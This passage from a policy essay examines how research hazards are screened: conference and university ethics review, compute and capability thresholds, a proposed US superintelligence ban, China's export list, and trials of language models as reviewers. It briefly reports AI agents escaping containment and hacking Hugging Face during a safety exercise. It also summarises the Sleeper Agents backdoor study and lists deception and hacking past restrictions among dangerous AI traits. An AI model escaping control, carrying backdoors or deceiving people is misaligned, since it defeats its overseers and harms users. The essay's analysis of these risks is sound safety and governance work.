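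The 17% is lower than anyone running such a review would want, but Nishi and colleagues did not judge whether each flag was justified, so the other 83% may include mistaken flags that authors were right not to act on. They also couldn't count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. On the other hand, some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the flag, since researchers often improve a project between conferences.

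NeurIPS got a very different response when it accepted papers conditionally. All eight papers it accepted this way in 2021 eventually appeared, which suggests that their authors made the changes. The comparison with ICLR is rough because the NeurIPS chairs chose conditions that authors could meet quickly. Still, authors have a strong reason to fix a paper when acceptance depends on it. Rejection may be a harsher penalty, but it ends the reviewers' influence and leaves authors with much less reason to make changes, since they can try another conference.

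### Stanford's review before the money arrives

Universities already have ethics boards that review experiments on people, but in the United States these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A board can therefore approve a study because its volunteers are safe, even if the resulting software would help a government spy on its citizens. Much AI research involves no human subjects, so the boards often don't review it.

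Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. The university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, does not release grant money until researchers complete the review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how the review worked in its first year.

1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant proposal. It describes the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explains how the project's design will reduce them.
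2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and passes on the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. Members came from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology.
4. The panel meets to discuss the difficult cases. It clears some proposals and asks the other researchers to respond to its comments.
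5. The panel's chairs work with those researchers until they have a reasonable plan, then make a recommendation. The institute keeps the final decision.

This is almost pure case-by-case review, and panel members themselves disagreed about how aggressively to raise problems or recommend rejection.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, or 39% of the total. It eventually supported all 41. The most common concerns included harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and dual use.

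One team wanted to build sensors that measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer or government could use for surveillance. The researchers had promised to take privacy seriously without saying how, so the panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting and a written reply that dealt mostly with protecting the study's data, the researchers also agreed to explain in every paper from the project why the privacy features matter. Another team planned to analyse images taken from a distance for environmental purposes. It argued that authoritarian states already had the resources to build such systems for surveillance. The panel replied that merely naming a possible misuse did not "carry teeth", but cleared the project without requiring an answer.

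In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew on five years of running Stanford's ethics review to argue that the National Science Foundation should encourage similar reflection in its own grants. Stanford HAI still listed the review panel's recommendations among its selection criteria in 2025.

### Why satisfied researchers are weak evidence

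Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 smaller projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, as did 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All 23 were willing to go through it again. This is a good result for a new administrative requirement, since researchers who resent a review will probably give it as little thought as they can.

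The researchers' feedback is weak evidence of whether the panel caught hazards. Researchers can judge whether the comments were helpful and the delay tolerable, but they are unlikely to know about a danger that both they and the panel overlooked. A panel that missed every serious risk might even be more popular with them, because it would ask for fewer changes. A review can also influence a project's design without making it safer, for example by adding a test for a problem that was never likely.

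The survey also did not measure what researchers would have done without the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a few people applied for the grants because of the review, so the participants may have been unusually interested in ethics. Participants who hoped to apply again also had a reason to be polite about the review.

The 41 proposals may have included nothing very dangerous. If 0.2% of AI proposals were seriously hazardous, as in the worked example at the start, a panel would have to review about 500 to see one on average. A perfect panel and a useless one could both have approved all 41. Stanford could learn more by giving the same proposals to two separate panels, as NeurIPS did with papers, or by adding invented proposals with known dangers. No published evaluation seems to have done either.

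### Early advice or a late check

The argument for early review is that researchers can still change their plans easily. A team that hasn't collected its data can ask people for consent, choose a different dataset or add a safeguard to the design. By the time a conference sees the paper, the experiments are usually finished and a student may need the publication to graduate. That makes it hard for reviewers to ask for another year of work, though they can still ask for an extra paragraph.

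The 58% at Stanford and the 17% at ICLR seem to support this, but they measure different things. Stanford's researchers reported whether the review had influenced their design in any way, while Nishi and colleagues looked for visible changes to the methods or procedures that had raised a particular concern. Comparing Stanford's original proposals with the finished papers in the same way might give a much lower figure.

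Early reviewers also have to judge work that doesn't exist yet. NeurIPS's ethics reviewers have found that some researchers submitted papers describing attacks on publicly available AI systems without properly warning the operators. Nobody reading the grant proposal could have known which flaws the team would find. A late reviewer can see what the researchers want to publish and can insist that they tell the operator first.

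That works only if the paper is still private. NeurIPS allows authors to post their papers online before or during the review, and many AI researchers do. Some research, as the Partnership on AI noted, never goes through peer review. An AI company that reviews its employees' work can stop them from publishing it, but a conference can only refuse to present it. Rejecting a paper that is already online takes away some prestige but doesn't reduce the hazard.

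A funder has more power over researchers who need its money, though none over those who don't. It also has to deal with projects that change after approval. Stanford planned to recheck each project's commitments in its annual grant report. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that approval before a study can become a formality, and that reviewers should also look back at what researchers did. Such review seems particularly important in AI, where a team may start with a general method and discover a worrying use for it halfway through.

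Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences review ethics before authors submit a full paper, and that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they submit the work elsewhere. Early review would be a lot of work for a conference with more than 20,000 submissions, unless it applied only to certain topics. Disclosure would take less work, and would stop authors from escaping a concern by waiting for new reviewers. Because so many flags are mistaken, the new conference would have to examine the concern afresh, and Nishi and colleagues suggest that an independent ethics reviewer do this. Disclosure would also depend on authors' honesty, because NeurIPS makes a rejected paper public only if the authors agree.

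A better use of the late check might be to enforce the early advice. A funder could record a few specific commitments, such as warning the operator of a vulnerable system or restricting access to a trained model. Before posting anything online, researchers would have to confirm that they had kept these commitments. Reviewers would then have a narrower question to answer than whether the research is ethical, and they would be more likely to agree.

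## Compute thresholds, capability thresholds and technology lists for AI

Reviewers at NeurIPS and Stanford mostly have to recognise dangerous projects without a rule that describes them. Governments and AI companies have tried to write such rules, based on how much computing power is used to train a model, what the model can do, or which listed technology it uses. Most of these criteria apply to models rather than research projects, but they also affect researchers because building and testing models is a large part of AI research.

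### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and companies training models above it had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted the same threshold in laws passed that year.

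| | Line | Treatment of research |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Exempts models made solely for scientific research, and most work before release |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Covered companies' "ongoing or planned activities", released or not |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | No general exemption; the largest developers also report on risks from internal use |
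| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | 10^26, plus a minimum cost | Exempts universities' academic research |

The EU's exemption gives laboratories a lot of freedom, on the assumption that a model does little harm before its release. That assumption has looked weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, as described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The American order would have required companies to report large models while still training them.

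### Working out the number

For most language models, anyone who knows two figures can estimate training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
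|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The formula is quite accurate. Meta's largest model of 2024 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. For those numbers the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta published.

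A regulator who doesn't trust the developer's figure can estimate the training compute from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy. It performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second and crosses the EU's threshold after about 29 days. A false figure would be hard to defend against the company's bills for chips and electricity. The developer can also do this calculation before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do, and no other criterion for AI is as easy to check that early.

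### What compute misses

Compute is a weak proxy for danger because developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, on a model with 671 billion parameters. The formula counts only the 37 billion parameters that the model used for any one token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. R1 still roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time in mathematics and coding, partly by working longer on each answer, which a count of training operations leaves out.

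Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, if training a model takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations today, training an equally capable one in two years would take 4.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

The threshold also covers a growing number of models that are far less capable than the most advanced ones. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so that standard rises every year, while the compute threshold stays fixed until officials change it. Meta's 2024 model will therefore remain above the threshold however far it falls behind newer models. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations.

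European officials can correct some of these errors. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it considers factors such as test results, training data and the number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception. The threshold therefore settles the easy cases, and in the others it determines whether the Commission or the developer has to make the argument.

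Designation applies only to general-purpose models, so it doesn't help with specialised ones. EvolutionaryScale's protein-design model, ESM3, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold but ten times the repealed American threshold for biological models. Under the Commission's guidelines, general-purpose models generate language, images or video, so the EU rules probably don't cover a protein model at all. The American threshold would have covered ESM3, but also any equally large model trained only on harmless proteins.

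A larger gap is that no threshold for training compute, however low, would flag research that involves no training. Lermen and colleagues unmasked pseudonymous forum users with models that other companies had already trained, and Microsoft's team found the flaw in DNA screening with existing design tools.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine closely, but advise against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. This seems right for large general-purpose models. The testing and paperwork required of a flagged developer cost little compared with a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, but crossing a compute threshold would be a poor reason to forbid a model.

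### Capability thresholds inside companies

A capability threshold is closer to the danger than a compute threshold because it describes what a model can do. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crossed the lower weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It crossed the higher threshold if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the test is whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The 2021 baseline makes the test more definite, but somebody still has to decide how much help is meaningful.

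In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold, so it adopted the stricter protections, accepting the risk of a false positive. By September 2026 the company was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its current thresholds, which covers weapons that already exist. The higher threshold covers novel chemical or biological weapons. In November the company judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it.

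That second judgment is much harder to test. Researchers can test whether novices with a model do better at ordinary laboratory tasks than novices without one, but they can't ask a team to build a new biological weapon to check the model's advice. Evaluators have to use safer substitutes, such as design exercises and the opinions of biologists who have worked with the model, and then decide what these imply about building a real weapon. Two well-informed biologists could disagree about the same results. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

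A company also has a commercial interest in whether its model crosses a threshold, because crossing one brings expensive precautions, and the company wrote the threshold itself. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview when its criteria did not require it, which is some evidence that companies do not always put commercial interest first. But the decision also shows that the criteria had missed something Anthropic's staff considered dangerous. Evaluators find the dangers they have listed, and companies' first lists mostly covered weapons, hacking and automated AI research.

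Capability thresholds also apply only after the research that produced the ability is finished, because evaluators can't test a model until some version of it exists. The company can still protect or withhold the model, but it can't use the test to decide whether to do the research, whereas a funder could make that decision before the work starts.

### A ban based on "precursor" traits

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system. Casar objects to relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. He told reporters that this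 is "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly. It includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It doesn't specify whether the human is an average person or an expert, which greatly affects which systems qualify. Press accounts of the bill itself mention only systems that exceed human ability, so the sponsors may have narrowed this part. A second part of the definition covers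 systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, a capability no evaluator could test directly.

The bill's reach depends more on a second definition. A "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the six listed ones include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
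- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and it would count use solely within a company as deployment. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this would outlaw systems already in use. In their own press release, the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the traits. Reason is a libertarian magazine that could be expected to dislike the bill, but its argument relies only on the bill's text and the sponsors' description of current models, and it seems hard to rebut.

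Supporters could answer that the bill is meant to cover current models, and that it should if those models are dangerous. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and told the Associated Press that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. It is hard to say which capable models would remain legal, since almost any chatbot can deceive someone if its user asks it to bluff in a game.

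Safety research would be among the false positives. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. They did this to test whether standard safety training would remove the deception, and it often didn't. Read literally, the bill would make it a crime to build or keep such a model. The prohibition covers any person, which would presumably include a graduate student with a small model on a laptop. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, nevertheless describes the target as "AI oligarchs".

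The vagueness matters more because the penalties, according to Reason, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a researcher could face prison for misjudging whether a system "greatly" speeds up research. A scientist who misjudges an equally vague term in the 2026 definition of dangerous gain-of-function research risks losing federal funding for up to five years.

A numerical threshold would help, but applying it would still take judgment. Anthropic's policy sets one for a similar danger, at two years of progress compressed into one. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research (Reason). Whether this meets that threshold depends on whether well-specified tasks represent progress in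 general, and on whether AI has to account for all of the doubling or only most of it.

The bill would probably miss fewer dangerous systems than a compute threshold, because it would cover systems of any size. It could still miss dangerous ideas, because the prohibitions that Reason describes apply to systems. A paper explaining a much cheaper way to train a dangerous system might be legal to publish, and a developer abroad could use it. The only protection against that would be the international agreements that the bill would direct the government to seek.

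In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, says he wants a federal AI agency. He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but thinks the bill's permanent ban goes too far. A pause has an advantage as a screening rule because officials can correct a bad definition when they renew the pause. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

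### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reports that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

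China has controlled technology this way for years. The *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), from the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology, has one list of technologies that nobody may export "under any circumstances" and a much longer list of restricted ones. The catalogue doesn't explain how officials decide whether to allow a restricted export, which other laws cover, so an exporter can use it to check whether a technology needs permission but not how likely permission is.

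Lists like this can serve purposes other than safety. In August 2020, while the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added technology for personalised recommendations to the catalogue. This gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm. The timing makes it unlikely that a new safety concern prompted the addition.

The 2026 draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company might need permission to install a model on a foreign hospital's computers, while a foreign criminal could use the same model online without this counting as an export. The distinction makes some sense for preventing misuse, because a company that offers a model online keeps control of it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. It makes more sense as a way to protect Chinese technology,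 since online users never get a copy of the model.

Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt. This avoids pointless false positives, because an export licence can't recall something that anyone can download, but it also means the list doesn't cover the most widely available hazards. In January 2025, the United States similarly introduced export controls on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted those whose developers had published them. The Trump administration announced the end of that rule four months later, before companies had to comply.

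An exemption for published work still requires judgment. A paper may describe a training method without the code, data and practical experience that make it work, so officials would have to decide how much of the technology is public. The exemption could also reward researchers for publishing sensitive work quickly to avoid the controls. The draft partly addresses this by requiring a simplified licence for open-source exports of listed technologies, which would let officials examine a model before its release. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the 23 technologies have to register in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

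## Language models as screeners of research

A list of dangerous agents or technologies is useful only if somebody checks each project against it. Language models can do this quickly and cheaply. They might also be able to imitate an expert who decides case by case, which would be more valuable but is harder to test. Researchers tried both in 2026, though mostly on questions other than whether research is dangerous.

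### Screening bioRxiv

Biologists use the website bioRxiv to share preprints, papers that no journal has reviewed yet. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched only the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for dual-use content.

1. A program looked for the names of listed pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons, and for certain technical and policy terms. The researchers took these from the 2024 US policy on dual-use research and from the control list of the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate their export controls.
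2. The researchers selected the 1,000 most recent preprints that matched.
3. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, scored each one from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (explicit evidence) on 17 criteria. Nine were dual-use categories, such as making a pathogen more virulent. Three were indicators of pandemic potential. The other five, which the researchers called governance markers, covered practical details that might help someone misuse the work.
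4. The model repeated the scoring three times, with the categories in a different order each time. The researchers averaged the results and counted a preprint as flagged if it averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

| Stage | Preprints |
|---|---|
| Collected | 52,713 |
| Kept by the keyword search | 2,361 (4.5%) |
| Scored by the model | 1,000 |
| Flagged on at least one criterion | 232 |
| Flagged on a dual-use category | 114 |
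| Flagged on a pandemic indicator | 142 |
| Flagged on a governance marker | 53 |
| Flagged on all three kinds | 13 |

The model therefore read less than 2% of the collection. If it had flagged the same share of the other 1,361 matches, the total would have been about 550, or 1% of the original preprints.

Sharma and colleagues don't argue that the flagged preprints are dangerous, and many probably aren't. One pandemic indicator covers any research on a pathogen that could plausibly spread widely, which would include a lot of ordinary work on COVID-19. The sample answer in the model's instructions is even broader, giving a score of 3 for "enhancement" to a study of how well bird-flu strains from people, cattle and a mountain lion spread among hamsters. The definition requires deliberate enhancement, but the study's title describes only a comparison of strains. Since 3 is enough for a flag,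 the instructions push the model towards false positives.

### Errors the study could not count

The study had no expert labels to compare with the scores, so it can't estimate either error rate. False positives would be fairly easy to check, because a few biosecurity experts could read all 232 flagged abstracts within days. False negatives would take much more work to find, because they could be among the 768 preprints the model cleared or the 50,352 the keyword search discarded.

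As controls, the researchers scored 500 random preprints from the discarded group and 500 from arXiv, a server used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The average scores were 0.020 and 0.001, far below the 2.5 that random scoring would give. This test is easy to pass, because a program that always answered zero would also pass it.

The average also doesn't show whether any individual preprint scored high. Over 17 criteria and 500 preprints, an average of 0.020 amounts to a total of 170 points, which could include several dozen scores of 3 or none. Even if none of the 500 deserved a flag, the share of the discarded group that did could be as high as 0.6% (the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^500 is 5%). That would be about 300 missed preprints, more than half as many as the whole screen would have flagged. A keyword search is particularly likely to miss new hazards,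 since an AI-designed protein may not have a name on any list.

The researchers measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. When GPT-4.1 scored the same abstracts three times, only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and none reached 0.80. The lowest values were for details about making or weaponising an agent, which would be very important to a security reviewer.

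Some of the reporting is also confusing. The reliability table and the model's instructions use different names for several categories. The study reports an average score of 1.16 for the 1,000 preprints, but its chart shows hardly any scores of 1 or more, so one of these is presumably wrong. Sharma and colleagues describe the work as ongoing and plan to compare the scores with experts' judgments and to read full papers. For now, the study shows that a model can sort a large collection by written criteria, but not how well.

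### Written criteria in systematic reviews

Error rates are better measured for a similar task, screening papers for systematic reviews. In these reviews, researchers try to find every study on a question by checking thousands of titles and abstracts against written criteria. People have already made many of these decisions, so a model's answers can be compared with theirs. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes a test on medical reviews in which GPT-4 correctly included 76% of the relevant papers and excluded 91% of the irrelevant ones.

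At those rates, the funder in the worked example would catch about 15 of its 20 hazardous projects and wrongly flag about 900 harmless ones. Newer models should do better, but recognising a hazard is harder than, say, telling whether a study tested a certain drug.

GPT-4's overall accuracy in the medical test was 91%, but a screen that approved all 10,000 of the funder's projects would be 99.8% accurate while catching none of the risky ones. For the same reason, the 96% accuracy reported in Enago's *The Results of Manuscript Screening Using Gen AI* is less informative than the 86% recall, the share of real problems found. Enago sells services to authors and publishers. Its system checks manuscripts for problems such as missing sections and signs of misconduct, and sends doubtful cases to people.

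Models can also misunderstand the criteria. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), an analysis of errors in six studies, found that models' answers depend on how the instructions are worded. It recommends using models to double-check people's decisions. In hazard screening, a model could reread the projects that a committee has approved, and a mistaken flag would require little more than another look.

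### Predicting experts' preferences

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them, with four assigned to each group of three proposals, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68% for judgments the researcher was highly confident in, but stayed near chance for the rest. To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

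The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. No other model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test is too small to rank the models.

Two of the models' weaknesses would matter in any screening system. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, in a sample of only 18 pairs. A hazard screener with the same weakness might favour a proposal because it closely followed the funder's call.

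Readers of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models could not, and that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. One author conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. This matters for comparisons with real committees, because a lone reviewer who skims a proposal may not reach 77% either.

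Models do much better when they can find out whether they were right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the best human expert's score with less than half the computing power (an estimated factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. But the model saw the result of each experiment before designing the next. A hazard screener almost never learns whether a project it approved caused harm, so TASTE is probably the closer comparison.

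### AI and human peer reviewers

Conferences and journals have adopted language models for reviewing research faster than funders have. The 2026 conference of AAAI, an AI research society, had a model review all 22,977 submissions to its main track. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the reviews took less than 24 hours and cost less than $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered by donating computing credits. In 5,834 survey responses, participants preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

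In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from AI and human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence 60% of the time, compared with 48% for each paper's best human reviewer. The models made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important. About a quarter of the issues the models raised were not mentioned by any human reviewer.

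The models had one advantage because the researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made almost nine on average, including small points that lowered the reviewers' scores. Still, this is a strong result for models from late 2025, and it makes it hard to defend a blanket claim that AI can't judge research. The models' common mistakes included not knowing the conventions of a small field and losing track of material spread across a long paper and its supplementary files.

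### Quality and danger

A good peer reviewer might be a poor judge of hazard, because the clear methods, complete data and convincing results that make a paper better can also make it easier to misuse. A sloppy paper on a dangerous technique may be fairly safe because nobody could reproduce it. A model that has learned to reward reproducibility could therefore rate papers higher for the details that a hazard reviewer would remove.

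Much of the information about danger is also outside the paper. Microsoft's study of altered toxins was riskier before the DNA companies patched their checks than afterwards, although the science was the same. A model reading the manuscript would not have information on whether the patches were in use unless someone supplied it. Judging quality also depends on outside knowledge, but the correctness of an equation does not change when a DNA company updates its checks.

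The AAAI team tested its system by planting errors in published papers and checking whether the system found them, a method that could be useful for both tasks. Someone testing a hazard screener could similarly add a dangerous aim or method to harmless proposals, with biosecurity experts keeping the test files secure. Past cases are too scarce to replace such a test, since NIH referred so few projects for department-level review. The planted cases would have to be new, because a model may remember a published paper and the controversy about it. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) plan to deal with this problem by having a model rate papers before any human evaluation of them is public.

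A model might have an advantage over people in judging danger because it could compare a new paper with thousands of others to look for hazardous combinations. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

### Trials by funders

Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, is exploring AI-assisted assessment of grant proposals, starting with a retrospective trial. Applications to UKRI have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. A trial on old proposals can't harm any applicant, and researchers can compare the model's answers with the human panels' decisions.

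Open University's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a project that uses UKRI's funded and unfunded applications and gives models four jobs: filtering out weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, summarising the other reviewers' opinions, and scoring separate criteria such as originality. Filtering is the riskiest of these if no person reads the proposals the model rejects. Innovation and Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) advises using AI for pre-screening and sorting applications, but not for peer review or final funding decisions.

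At least one British funder has already used "AI triage" to reject proposals, to the dismay of researchers, according to a report in *Science* listed on the University of Sheffield's page *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*

The evidence for letting a model reject proposals is thin. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström, 2026) compared models' scores with experts' scores from an old funding competition and found an average rank correlation of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Using only titles and summaries, the best model reached 0.33, about half the correlation between human reviewers. The sample was small, but Sandström thinks models may be useful for breaking ties or for an initial sort.

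All of these trials are about quality. No funder, journal or preprint server seems to have published a trial of a language model that screens for hazard.

### One blind spot everywhere

Suppose a funder, a university and a journal each screen a hazardous project, and each catches 90% of hazards. If they make mistakes independently, all three will miss the project 0.1% of the time. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, all three will miss it 10% of the time, a hundred times as often. Running the model repeatedly, as Sharma and colleagues did, averages out random variation but can't correct an error the model makes on every run.

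Using models from different companies would help, but perhaps not much. Kim and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that pairs of AI reviewers raised the same issues 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Sandström's models also agreed with each other more than with the experts. Human reviewers are inconsistent, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, but because they disagree, one may catch a project that another misses. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend AI reviewers as complements to human ones. A screening office could follow this advice by having people read everything the model flags and a random sample of the projects it clears.

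### Authors who learn the screener's wording

When a language model screens research, anyone with access to the same model can try different abstracts until one passes, which they can't do with a biosafety committee. Most would mean no harm and only want to avoid a delay. Many researchers already write with language models. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a study of US grant proposals which found that growing use of language models had made the ideas more generic. If authors also use a model to remove whatever triggers a flag, hazardous proposals will look more like ordinary ones.

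Keeping the screener's instructions secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent researchers from checking the criteria or predicting the result. Sharma and colleagues released their prompts. A compromise would be to publish the criteria but keep the exact prompt and test cases private. Reading the full methods and code, as Sharma and colleagues plan to do, would also help, because it is easier to reword an abstract than to disguise an experiment.

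Authors' names can influence a model too. Reinstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which models favoured papers from elite institutions and prominent men. Removing names is a simple remedy when screening for hazards, but not when screening for research security, because officials then need to check the researchers' affiliations.

### Unpublished work on someone else's computers

An institution that uses a commercial model normally has to send its files to the company that runs the model. For unpublished hazardous research, this adds another place where the work could leak. It could also give an AI company an early look at a competitor's results. The British funder's "AI triage" led to a dispute about data security, according to the Sheffield page.

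An institution can avoid this by running a model on its own computers. The University of Sheffield's *Prof Mike Thelwall wins grant to use large language models* describes a project that does so for grant proposals, in a highly secure computing environment. Sharma and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It seems to have been less consistent than GPT-4.1. Based on the figures for each criterion, it reached the 0.67 minimum on five criteria, compared with eight for GPT-4.1, although the study's own summary gives ten. Without expert labels, nobody can tell which model was right more often.

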